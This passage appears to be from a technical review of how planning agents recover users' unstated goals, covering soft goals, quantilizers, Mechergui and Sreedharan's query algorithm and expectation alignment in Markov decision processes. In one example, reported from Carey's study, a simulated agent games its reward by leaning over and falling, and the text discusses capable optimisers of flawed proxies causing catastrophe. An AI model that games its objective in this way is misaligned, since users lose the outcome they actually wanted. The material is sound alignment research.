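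Making everything a soft goal would create a different problem. If the robot's arm jams and the fresh jar is unreachable, a planner with a soft goal accepts the penalty, even a large one, and serves stale tea. With a hard requirement, it finds no plan and can report this. People also seem to want both kinds. In *U-Define* (2026), users of a language-model planner could set hard and soft constraints, and they judged the system less useful and less satisfying when the soft ones were removed. Seven participants valued soft constraints for adapting plans to changing needs, although users did not fully trust the system's ratings of how well a plan met these constraints.

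Even a robot that knows every attribute can have the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent with accurate data on how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Buying cheaper ingredients increases the number of meals but lowers satisfaction. For some weighting of the two, the agent's best policy sacrifices satisfaction completely. Similarly, with w set to 3, the tea robot would take leaf quality into account and still serve the leaves rated 2.

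Few users could state their own w, but a cost limit may be easier to give. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) distinguishes *net-benefit planning*, which subtracts costs from utilities as above, from *oversubscription planning*, which seeks as much utility as possible within a cost budget. A user who allows three steps in the out-of-reach kitchen gets leaves rated 7, and one more step would raise that to 9. A user told of both options might well extend the budget. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) starts from the same observation that stated preferences omit trade-offs which concrete options reveal.

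### What the definition of a misaligned goal leaves out

These distinctions don't affect whether a goal is misaligned as Mechergui and Sreedharan define it. A single bad plan makes a goal misaligned, whatever the plan costs, so the request for tea is misaligned in all three kitchens.

The definition also doesn't limit pointless actions. A robot could make perfect tea and then knock the sugar bowl off the counter, and the final state would still contain `tea-made`. Because nearly every request fails this test, it doesn't help a user decide which requests need more care.

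*Expectation Alignment*, also by Mechergui and Sreedharan, uses a narrower test. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a reward function counts as misspecified only if at least one *optimal* policy fails one of the user's expectations. By this test, the request for the jars is misspecified in the out-of-reach kitchen but not in the favourites-first kitchen. This is much closer to what a user would complain about.

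However, the broad definition suits the many planners that stop at a valid plan without proving that it is the cheapest. The procedure that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose for recovering the full goal also returns any valid plan. Such planners can return a bad plan even when a better one costs less. Moving one jar by a few steps can also reverse the result of the narrow test, while the result of the broad test stays the same until someone throws the stale leaves away.

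A measure of degree would tell us more than either. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* scores a revised request by how well the plans it admits, out of all legal plans, match those the user would accept. Ignoring detours, {`tea-made`} admits five plans here, and the user accepts three of them. That share is the same however the jars are arranged, so it has to be combined with some account of which plan the robot will choose. The paper therefore tests which way of scoring the match best predicts what a planner finds.

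### Would a less exacting optimiser help?

To avoid the trouble in the out-of-reach kitchen, the robot could search less thoroughly for the cheapest plan. It could use *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. Suppose it accepts any jar within three steps and picks one of those at random. In the out-of-reach kitchen, it now serves stale tea two times in three instead of every time. If it accepts all five jars, the figure drops to 40% there but rises from zero to 40% in the favourites-first kitchen. Relaxing the standard moves the figure towards the base rate from above or below, but not past it. It has no effect if the robot searches the jars in order of distance and stops at the first acceptable one, because that is still the nearest jar.

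Random choice works well when bad options are rare. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. With two stale jars out of five, a random pick is much riskier, so the robot needs a better source of options than the whole shelf.

The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, uses human behaviour as that source. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks those actions by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction f of the probability, and picks one of the remaining actions at random. With f = 1 it imitates people, and as f approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser limited to things people might do.

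In the jar example, suppose the members of the out-of-reach household know tea well. They take the nearest jar 5% of the time, the next one 5%, and the remaining three 20%, 30% and 40%, so they drink stale tea one time in ten. A robot with f = 0.5 keeps the lowest-cost half of that probability, which is the full share of the three nearest jars and two-thirds of the fourth jar's share. It then doubles each jar's remaining probability so that the total is 100%.

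| Fraction kept, f | Chance of stale tea | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the household) | 10% | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.10 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary cost-minimiser | 100% | 1.00 |

Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/f times the expected harm from its base distribution, whatever the harm consists of. The robot reaches that limit exactly at each value of f in the table, because the stale jars have the lowest cost and are never excluded. Keeping half the distribution saves less than one step per pot and doubles the amount of stale tea. Some users may accept that trade-off, but the bound is useful only when the household's own rate of bad outcomes is low and f is not too small.

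Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization has the best guarantee when the part of the user's utility missing from the objective has an upper limit, for example when stale leaves count as a penalty and good ones earn nothing extra. If the missing part has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure optimisation guarantees more. Carey also ran three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was a poor guide to real performance. In one, a one-legged hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the optimising agents in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, at f = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two.

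Repetition weakens the guarantee. With f = 0.5, the robot takes the nearest jar on 10% of mornings, while the household takes it on 5%. The robot is therefore four times as likely as the household to take it on two given mornings in a row, and about a thousand times as likely on ten. This could matter when harm builds up over a run of similar choices, such as emptying a jar that the family was saving. It does not matter for stale tea, because each cup does its harm separately. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

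Opinions differ on whether limiting an optimiser is worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that for any amount of information about the true objective, however small, some proxy carrying that much improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It also finds that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy is astronomically detailed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile in practice, because it restricts planning everywhere, including where the objective is sound.

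In the tea example, the quantilizer does better than random choice only because of the household's habits. A robot that has watched people make tea often enough to estimate those percentages has also seen them walk past the two nearest jars nine times out of ten, which is good evidence that something is wrong with the leaves.

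## Inferring the full goal from a plan the user suggests

A robot that has never watched the household make tea may still have a plan the user suggested. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea story, the user suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't follow this plan, but a user who would accept any tea would have had no reason to mention a ladder, since there were leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The plan is therefore a clue that the user wants the good leaves, which the request left out, even though the plan rests on a false belief.

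Their approach, *human-aware goal alignment*, treats the plan as evidence about the result the user wants, not as instructions. Unlike in explicable planning, where a robot tries to behave as the user expects, the robot may depart completely from the suggested plan as long as the outcome satisfies the user.

### Simulating the plan as the user imagines it

The robot begins by working out what state the user thinks the plan would produce. It can't do this in its own model, where climbing is impossible and the result of the plan is undefined. Instead it runs the plan, πᴴ, in the *user's model of the robot*, which consists of the starting state the user believes in, Iᴴ, and the fluents and actions the user believes in, Dᴴ. The result is the *expected end state*:

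Sᴴ = T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ).

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the suggested plan would satisfy the user completely if the world worked as the user believes. The full goal then lies somewhere between the request and the expected end state:

Gᴴ ⊆ G∗ ⊆ Sᴴ.

The expected end state is an upper bound on the full goal because it contains every requirement, usually along with many details the user doesn't care about.

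We can show this by adding a ladder to the two-jar kitchen. In the user's model, the robot can climb the ladder but can't raise its arm. In the robot's own model, it can carry the ladder and raise its arm but can't climb. If we leave out the arm and gripper for now, the suggested plan ends in the state {`tea-made`, `fresh-leaves-used`, `ladder-used`, `ladder-at-cupboard`, `kettle-empty`}. The user asked only for `tea-made`. Of the other four fluents, `fresh-leaves-used` is the unstated requirement and the rest are by-products of how the user pictured the job, but the robot doesn't have this information.

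The user could also describe how they would make the tea themselves, perhaps by standing on a chair. The method is the same, except that the robot simulates the plan in the user's model of their own abilities.

### When the robot asks and when it stops

The algorithm tries to get by without questions and asks only if it has to.

1. Look for a plan that achieves the stated goal. If there is none, report this and stop.
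2. Look for a plan that achieves the whole expected end state. If there is one, use it without asking anything, because it must also achieve the full goal.
3. Otherwise, put the unstated fluents of the expected end state in a queue, with the most useful ones to ask about at the front.
4. Ask whether the user needs the fluent at the front of the queue.
5. If the answer is yes, add the fluent to the confirmed requirements. If no plan achieves these together with the stated goal, report that no plan exists and stop. Otherwise go back to step 4.
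6. If the answer is no, drop the fluent. Look for a plan that achieves the stated goal, the confirmed requirements and everything still in the queue. If there is one, use it. Otherwise go back to step 4.

If the queue runs out, the robot has identified the full goal exactly and can plan for it. The algorithm therefore always finds a plan that satisfies the full goal if one exists, and it never needs more queries than there are unstated fluents in the expected end state.

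In the kitchen, step 2 fails because the robot can't make `ladder-used` true. Suppose it asks about that fluent and the user says the ladder doesn't matter. The robot can achieve everything else, so it raises its arm, takes the fresh jar and brews good tea. It never asks whether the leaves must be fresh, because the user expected fresh ones and the robot can provide them.

The robot treats the ladder's position the same way. Before making the tea, it fetches the ladder and stands it next to the cupboard, even though nobody will climb it. If those two actions cost 1 each, the plan costs 8 instead of 6. One more question would have made them unnecessary, but Mechergui and Sreedharan define the robot's objective as minimising the number of queries rather than the cost of the plan.

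### Why a detour is informative

To order the queue, the robot estimates how likely each fluent is to belong to the full goal. The formula adapts a method that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2010 for goal recognition, the task of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do:

p(f ∈ G∗) ∝ exp(−β |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|).

Here C(πᴴ) is the cost of the suggested plan, and π_f is the cheapest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and the fluent f. β measures how reliably people choose lower-cost plans. The cost difference inside the bars is never negative because the suggested plan achieves f, so π_f can't cost more than it does.

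These costs are invented. Fetching, placing and climbing the ladder cost 1 each and, as before, taking a jar costs 1 and brewing costs 2, so the ladder plan costs 6. With β = 1, the value in the paper's experiments, the weights are as follows.

| Fluent | Cheapest way to make tea and achieve it, in the user's model | Cost | Difference from 6 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fresh-leaves-used` | The ladder plan | 6 | 0 | 1 |
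| `ladder-used` | The ladder plan | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| `ladder-at-cupboard` | Fetch and place the ladder, then brew stale leaves | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| `kettle-empty` | Brew stale leaves | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |

Someone who only wanted tea could have suggested a plan costing 3, so the extra 3 needs an explanation. A wish for fresh leaves explains all of it, and a wish to have the ladder next to the cupboard explains part of it. A wish for an empty kettle explains none of it, since every pot of tea empties the kettle. A larger β penalizes unexplained cost more heavily. At β = 3, the weight for the ladder's position drops to 0.05 as well.

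The formula can't separate the leaves from the use of the ladder, because each accounts for the whole detour. Only the user can settle which one mattered. The formula also gives a low weight to any requirement that every plan in the user's model would meet, so it treats the user as no more likely to care that the tea contains water than that the kettle ends up empty. The upper bound prevents most of the damage, because the robot provides the water anyway if it can.

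The robot then calculates the value of asking about each fluent:

V_Q(f) = p(f ∈ G∗) × V(f ∈ G∗) + (1 − p(f ∈ G∗)) × V(f ∉ G∗).

The two V terms measure how sure the robot would be, after a yes or a no, about whether it can achieve the full goal. Calculating them exactly could mean testing every combination of unstated fluents. There are 16 combinations in this kitchen and about 36 quadrillion when there are 55 fluents. Mechergui and Sreedharan use an approximation that takes less computation, based on F̂, the set of fluents in the expected end state that the robot can't achieve together. If f is impossible for the robot, a yes has the value 1, because the robot would then know it can't achieve the full goal. Otherwise, the value of a yes is the product of the probabilities of all the fluents in F̂. The value of a no is the same product with f left out. If the probabilities are independent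 of one another, the approximation never exceeds the true value.

### Why the tea took 4.2 questions

Mechergui and Sreedharan report that in the tea example, F̂ contains only the fluent for using the ladder. By their formula, one question should then be enough. A "yes" about the ladder has value 1, and so does a "no", because leaving out the ladder leaves an empty product, which equals 1. The ladder question therefore scores 1 whatever p(`ladder-used`) is. Every other question scores p(`ladder-used`), which can't be higher than 1, so the ladder question should come first or tie for first, and a single "no" should end the questioning.

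Over ten runs, however, the algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average and 8 at most. A master's thesis based on the work of Mechergui and Sreedharan repeats both figures without explaining the discrepancy.

Tied scores are a plausible cause. The formula for p fixes the weights only up to a constant. If the software uses them as probabilities without rescaling, p(`ladder-used`) is 1, every question scores 1, and the order of the queue is arbitrary. The robot then asks irrelevant questions until it reaches the one about the ladder. With eight fluents in random order, this takes 4.5 questions on average and sometimes all 8, which is close to the reported figures. Rescaling the four weights in the table to add up to 1 would lower p(`ladder-used`) to 0.41 and put the ladder question clearly first. If ties are the cause, the remedy is to break them in favour of fluents that the robot can't achieve.

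### At least as hard as planning

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that it is *PSPACE-hard* to decide whether a robot can find a plan for the full goal with at most K queries. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

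The proof turns an arbitrary planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The robot's model is the original planning problem. The user's model contains an action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal at once, and the user suggests a plan consisting of that single action. K equals the number of fluents, so the robot may ask about every fluent. The robot can satisfy the user if and only if the original planning problem has a plan. Any fast method for goal alignment would therefore also be a fast method for planning, which nobody expects to find.

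All the difficulty in this construction comes from planning. The robot has enough queries to learn the full goal, but it still faces the original problem. The theorem therefore does not show how much harder the problem gets when the robot must also choose its questions well.

### Results on 25 planning problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five problems from each of five domains used in international planning competitions. In Blocksworld, a gripper stacks blocks. Driverlog and Logistics involve deliveries, Elevators involves moving passengers, and Rover involves a vehicle collecting data on another planet. In each problem, the full goal was the competition's original goal, and the researchers deleted one randomly chosen fluent from it to produce the stated goal. The robot's model was the original domain. They randomly deleted preconditions and delete effects from it to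 produce the user's model, so the simulated user thought some actions were easier or had fewer consequences than they did. They ran the algorithm ten times per problem, with a program answering every query correctly.

| Domain | Problems solved without a query | Average queries in the others, out of the most possible |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 6.4 of 7, 2.6 of 3, 5.9 of 7, 3.8 of 4, 7.3 of 8 |
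| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 14.0 of 25, 6.7 of 24 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.8 of 12, 9.8 of 12, 10.3 of 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected without asking any questions. One of these was a Rover problem with 69 unstated fluents, too many to ask the user about one by one. The algorithm took at most about 5 seconds on any of the 13, and about 35 seconds on the slowest problem with queries, not counting the time a real person would take to answer.

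The results for the other 12 problems are much less impressive. Their averages add up to 121 questions asked out of a possible 192, or 63%. Mechergui and Sreedharan link the poor results in Blocksworld to the small number of fluents there. Another likely reason is that a block can be in only one place. A user who overlooks a delete effect may expect a block to be on the table and on top of another block at the same time, which no robot can achieve. Users can make the same mistake about packages in Logistics, and the three Logistics problems that needed queries also used more than 80% of the possible questions.

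It's also unclear how much the ranking contributed. The algorithm was compared only with a robot that asks about every fluent, so the savings could come mostly from the rule for stopping early. If a single fluent stood in the way, a robot asking in random order would reach it about halfway through the queue on average, after 12 questions in the Driverlog problem, 13 in the first of the two Elevators problems and 28 in the Rover problem. The algorithm took 14.1, 14.0 and 29.3. More than one fluent may have stood in the way, and random order would then usually have needed more questions, but it would have been easy to test.

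The set-up left some parts of the algorithm untested. The full goal was always achievable, because it came from a solvable competition problem and the robot had the original domain as its model, so the algorithm never reached the exits that report "no plan exists". Each user omitted exactly one requirement. The errors in the user's model all made the robot seem more capable or less disruptive than it was, so the tests didn't cover users who also underestimate the robot, like the tea drinker who doesn't know about its arm. An optimal planner produced the suggested plans, so they contained no wasted steps.

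### Plans from real people

Plans that people write are less tidy. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) asked 61 people recruited online to describe a task for a hospital robot, first in ordinary language and then as a list of steps. Thirty were assigned the task of ensuring that a patient had ibuprofen and a doctor had an X-ray file. Software then removed any step that a later one implied, such as walking to the medicine before picking it up. This cut the lists by about half, from an average of 9.5 steps to 4.5 for people who completed the assigned task and from 5.9 to 3.1 for people who chose their own.

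Most of those extra steps were harmless because the robot would have taken them anyway, but some wasted effort. The robot took 22.3 actions on average when following the original lists for the set task, compared with 20.1 after filtering. This padding doesn't change the probability formula's ranking, because two pointless actions costing 1 each add 2 to every difference and so divide every weight by about 7.4. If the pointless actions have a lasting effect, such as a wiped counter, the queue gets longer by one fluent.

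A missing outcome is more serious. Of the 28 usable lists for the set task, 21 achieved both outcomes, five achieved one and two neither. If a suggested plan leaves out something the user needs, the expected end state is no longer an upper bound on the user's goal, so the robot can achieve that whole state without asking a question and still fail. The figures may overstate this risk, because Li and Porfirio checked the lists against what the robot would actually do. A participant who believed that approaching the patient would include handing over the ibuprofen wrote a list that works in their own model. The simulation that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose would recover the missing outcome, but only if the robot knew about that belief.

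Some participants in the study also cared about how the robot reached the end state. One said that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me", because they didn't trust the robot with the details. Among people who chose their own task, 40% put back at least one step that the software had removed. Mechergui and Sreedharan can accommodate such users by recording the procedure in fluents like `ladder-used`, which the user can then confirm. However, copying the steps can make the plan longer. When Li and Porfirio moved the objects in the hospital, the original lists for the set task took 25.1 actions, compared with 17.8 for versions in which participants could replace steps with the outcomes they wanted.

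The formula for p assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose efficient plans and make big mistakes less often than small ones. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky warn that goal recognition goes wrong when it relies on nearly optimal behaviour and the person behaves differently. People seem to allow for more mistakes when they infer someone's goal. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants watched a character use keys to reach gems, sometimes wasting keys so that it could never reach the gem it wanted. In one such case, participants recognised the intended gem as soon as the character unlocked the first door, although they knew it would never get there. A model that allowed for planning mistakes matched their judgements better than the noisily rational model did. The user with the ladder is in a similar position to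 the character, since the plan would be a sensible way to reach the good leaves if it were possible.

### What the robot has to know beforehand

The method depends on an accurate copy of the user's model, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the robot has. Suppose the robot knows that the user thinks it can climb but doesn't know that the user thinks the top jar holds fresh leaves. Its simulation ends with tea, a used ladder and an empty kettle, but without `fresh-leaves-used`. The robot asks about using the ladder, hears that it doesn't matter, and looks for the cheapest plan that achieves the rest, which is to stand the ladder next to the cupboard and brew the stale leaves. The robot has followed the algorithm correctly and can't tell that anything is wrong.

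Users may not have a definite model for the robot to copy. One of Li and Porfirio's participants wondered how much autonomy the robot had, and another wasn't sure whether it knew where the rooms were or who the doctor was. In their work on the reward version of the problem, Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a robot could start by learning the user's model instead of assuming it. The robot would then have to consider several possible end states, and it could safely act without asking the user only if its plan covered all the plausible ones.

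A missing fluent causes the same trouble as a missing belief, because it can't appear in the expected end state.

Wrong answers also have lasting effects, because the algorithm never asks about the same fluent twice. If the user carelessly says no to fresh leaves, the robot drops the requirement for good. If the user says yes to the ladder, perhaps thinking that the robot is offering to fetch it, the robot concludes that the job is impossible and makes no tea. Even if only 2% of answers were wrong, an interview of 29 questions, the average for the hardest Rover problem, would have a 44% chance of containing at least one error. When Sikes and Sreedharan gave a version of this task to language models, the model playing the user sometimes answered wrongly even though its prompt contained the full goal.

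The models also need fluents for the absence of unwanted side effects, such as `best-cups-untouched`. If they include `sugar-bowl-upright`, the user's expectation that the bowl will stay upright becomes part of the expected end state, and the robot protects the bowl without being told to.

Adding opposites for everything would make the robot ask more, however. The expected end state would then specify every detail, and step 2 would succeed only if the robot could reproduce it exactly. For example, the user imagines the robot climbing, so they expect the arm to be down at the end. But in the two-jar kitchen, every plan that uses the fresh leaves ends with the arm up, so the robot would have to ask about the arm as well as the ladder. The 25 test problems used the competition domains without such additions, so unchecked side effects may partly explain why 13 of them needed no query.

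### Options the user never considered

The probability formula compares the user's plan with cheaper plans in the user's model, as though the user had considered and rejected them. But a user who has forgotten the jar at the bottom of the cupboard suggests the ladder because they can think of no other way to get tea, so the suggestion isn't evidence of what leaf quality they want.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the expensive one because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

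They tested the effects in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated a route by choosing the best one from a limited set, according to a reward function that the robot didn't know. The robot inferred the reward function from that choice twice, once with the correct set of options and once with a wrong one. *Regret* is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. For scale, reaching the goal square was worth 2. They ran 24 trials for each type of error.

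| Type | Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones and extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones and extra ones | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every type, so the error usually did not change the robot's behaviour. Swapping the person's options with the robot's turns A1 into A2, and the robot's loss in one case equals its gain in the other.

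B3 is far worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives in the robot's set were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava, when the person disliked both.

Most of the sets in the experiment were random, but a fifth grid used a more natural bias. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot assumed the person had considered that route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666.

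Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Mechergui and Sreedharan's formula does roughly this by counting every plan in the user's model. With the user who forgot the bottom jar, the robot then overestimates how much they care about fresh leaves, and at worst takes more trouble over the tea than they needed. It is more dangerous for the robot's copy of the user's model to lack an option the user had in mind.

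Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check the set of options with the user. In the kitchen, it could ask whether they knew about the jar at the bottom of the cupboard. If they did, the ladder was a deliberate detour and the leaves are the likely reason. If they didn't, the robot has told them about an option they can accept or refuse.

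## Inferring the full goal from rewards and from steps the user thinks unavoidable

A user can give the robot a reward function instead of suggesting a plan, and leave it to work out how to score well. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the reward function as evidence of what the user expects to happen, just as they treat a suggested plan. The robot works out which results the user could have had in mind when choosing that reward, and aims for those results instead of the highest score. Tulli and colleagues start with only a goal and a range of guesses about what the user believes. Both methods use Markov decision processes, which allow actions to have uncertain results.

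### How often a robot visits each room

A *Markov decision process* has states and actions, like a classical planning problem, but an action can lead to several next states, each with a given probability. For example, trying a sticky door might put the robot in the next room with probability 0.9 and leave it where it was with probability 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot reached that state. Because the robot can't predict which outcome it will get, it needs a policy, which gives an action for every state, rather than a fixed sequence of actions.

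The process also has a reward function and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

Suppose a robot carrying tea starts in the kitchen and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the study, with γ = 0.9. It can reach the study in two moves through the hall, or in three through the living room and dining room, and then it stays there. The *occupancy frequency* of a room measures how often the robot is in it, with later steps discounted in the same way as rewards:

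x(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the robot is in s at step t).

| Policy | Kitchen | Hall | Living room | Dining room | Study | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Through the living room | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The occupancies in each row add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the result as a probability that no longer depends on time. Under the first policy, a robot with a 10% chance of switching off at every step would stop in the kitchen 10% of the time, in the hall 9% and in the study 81%.

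The value of a policy is the occupancy of each room times its reward, added up over the rooms. This makes the search for an optimal policy a *linear program*, the task of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, for which efficient standard software exists. The unknowns are the occupancies x(s, a) of each combination of state and action:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s) for every state s.

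Here r is the reward, T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s, and δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other. The constraint sets a room's occupancy to γ times the flow into it, plus 1 if the robot starts there. For the study in the first row, this gives 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) = 8.1, where the flow includes the study's own occupancy of 8.1 because the robot stays there.

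### From a reward back to expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what a user wants as a set of *expectations*, each of which limits the occupancy of one or more states. A user who wants tea in the study and no robot on the living-room carpet has two expectations: the study's occupancy must be greater than 0, and the living room's must equal 0. Another expectation could be that the robot spends less than 5% of the time in the hall.

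The user then picks a reward function for which every policy they think the robot might choose would meet all their expectations, given what they believe about the world. The reward function is still misspecified if a policy that is optimal in the robot's model violates one of those expectations.

Suppose the user believes the hall is clear and the terrace door is locked. In their model, going through the hall is the only optimal policy, so a reward for reaching the study is enough and they have no reason to mention the carpet. In fact, furniture blocks the hall and the terrace door is open. The robot can reach the study in three moves, either through the living room and dining room or through the terrace and garden. Both routes have a value of 7.29, so the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid the carpet.

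### Two switches with no suitable reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that there may be no "true" reward function behind the one the user wrote, so it may not be possible to fix the problem by finding it. They give the example of a robot that can press either of two switches. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more in either state. The user wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it.

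Let a and b be the rewards for pressing switches A and B. The user believes A is the safe switch, so they accept a reward function only if a > b. But B is actually the safe switch, so the robot reaches the safe state only if b > a. No reward function satisfies both conditions, so any that the user accepts sends the robot to the unsafe state.

The proof depends on the user being able to reward only the switch presses. This restriction holds because rewards in this framework belong to actions taken in states, and the robot has no actions in an end state. If the user could put a reward of 1 on being in the safe state, the difficulty would disappear. The user would expect the robot to press A, and the robot would press B, but it would still end up where the user wanted.

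This remedy works more widely. Suppose the user requires visits to only one state and forbids some others, and rewards can depend on the state. A reward of 1 for the required state and a large enough penalty for the forbidden ones will work in both the user's model and the robot's, provided that each model has a policy that meets the expectations.

With two required states, the theorem holds even if rewards can go anywhere. Suppose a user wants a night patrol to have some chance of appearing in each of two corridors, east and west. Button P really picks a corridor at random with equal odds, and button Q always sends the robot east. The user believes that Q picks at random and P always sends it west. Let p and q be the rewards for pressing the buttons, and e and w the discounted values of ending up in the east and west corridors. The user accepts the reward only if Q looks best:

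q + (e + w)/2 > p + w.

The robot patrols as the user wants only if P really is best:

p + (e + w)/2 > q + e.

Adding the two inequalities gives p + q + e + w > p + q + e + w, which is impossible.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should carry over the user's expectations, not the reward, from the user's model to its own. "Visit the study" means the same thing in both models, even though the user has the wrong route in mind.

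### Finding the states that might matter

The robot doesn't know the user's expectations, but it can narrow them down if it has a copy of the user's model. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider only expectations that forbid a state or require the robot to visit it, and they assume that the user expects the robot to follow an optimal policy.

A state can be forbidden only if *no* optimal policy in the user's model visits it, because otherwise the user would have rejected the reward. Similarly, a state can be required only if *every* optimal policy in that model visits it. In the house, the kitchen, hall and study are possibly required, and the living room, dining room, terrace and garden are possibly forbidden. The user actually requires only the study and forbids only the living room, and both are on the correct lists.

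Two linear programs sort the states. Both use the user's model and constrain the policy's value to equal the best possible value, which leaves only optimal policies.

To test whether a state is possibly forbidden, the robot adds a bonus for visiting it and solves the program. If the state's occupancy is still 0, no optimal policy visits it. To test whether a state is possibly required, the robot sets the state's occupancy to 0 and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it doesn't, every optimal policy visits that state. A grid of 11 by 11 squares has 121 states, so the robot solves up to 242 programs before it asks anything.

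A simpler method would treat high-reward states as required and low-reward states as forbidden. Mechergui and Sreedharan reject this because people also reward steps along the way, and may leave out states they think the robot is certain to visit or certain to miss. A user might reward entering the hall to guide the robot in the right direction, without caring whether it enters the hall.

### Asking about conflicts

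The robot next looks for a policy in its own model that visits every possibly required state and avoids every possibly forbidden one. If there is one, it needs no questions. Otherwise it finds out where the conflict lies with another linear program, which gives each candidate state s a penalty variable d(s) that can't be negative:

minimise Σ d(s)

subject to x(s) − d(s) = 0 for every possibly forbidden state, and x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0 for every possibly required state,

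together with the usual constraints on occupancy. A positive d(s) marks a state to ask about. The robot asks "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s?", turns each yes into a firm constraint, drops the state after a no, and solves the program again. It stops when it has a policy with no penalties or when the firm constraints are impossible to meet.

The constraint for required states has no effect as printed. Occupancies and penalties cannot be negative, so x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0 is true even if the robot never visits s. In the house, the printed program would allow the robot to wait in the kitchen forever. The robot would avoid the living room and every other room that might be forbidden, incur no penalty for missing the study, and ask nothing. The firm constraint for states that the user has confirmed as required, x(s) ≥ 0, has the same flaw.

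The constraint needs a positive threshold, such as x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0.01. With that change, the robot can't satisfy all the candidates in the house. If the program picks the route across the carpet, the robot asks whether it must visit the hall and avoid the living room and dining room. It learns that only the living room matters, then asks about the terrace and garden and learns that both are fine. That takes five questions in total. If the program picks the garden route first, the robot needs only three.

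Even then, the final policy may be a poor one, because linear programs can return policies that choose actions at random and the threshold occupancy of 0.01 is very low. A robot that waits in the kitchen and sets off with a chance of about 1 in 7,300 at each step would meet the threshold for the study, but the tea would be cold by the time it arrived. Raising the threshold could rule out distant states, because a single visit after 50 steps has an occupancy of only about 0.005. It would be better to keep the threshold low and, after settling all the conflicts, choose the policy that earns the most of the user's original reward. In the house, this sends the robot straight through the garden.

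The program minimises total occupancy, in which late visits count for little, rather than the number of questions. With γ = 0.9, passing through three possibly forbidden rooms at steps 20, 21 and 22 adds about 0.33 to this total, while passing through one at step 5 adds 0.59. The robot would choose the first route and ask three questions when one might have been enough.

### When the user has misjudged the reward

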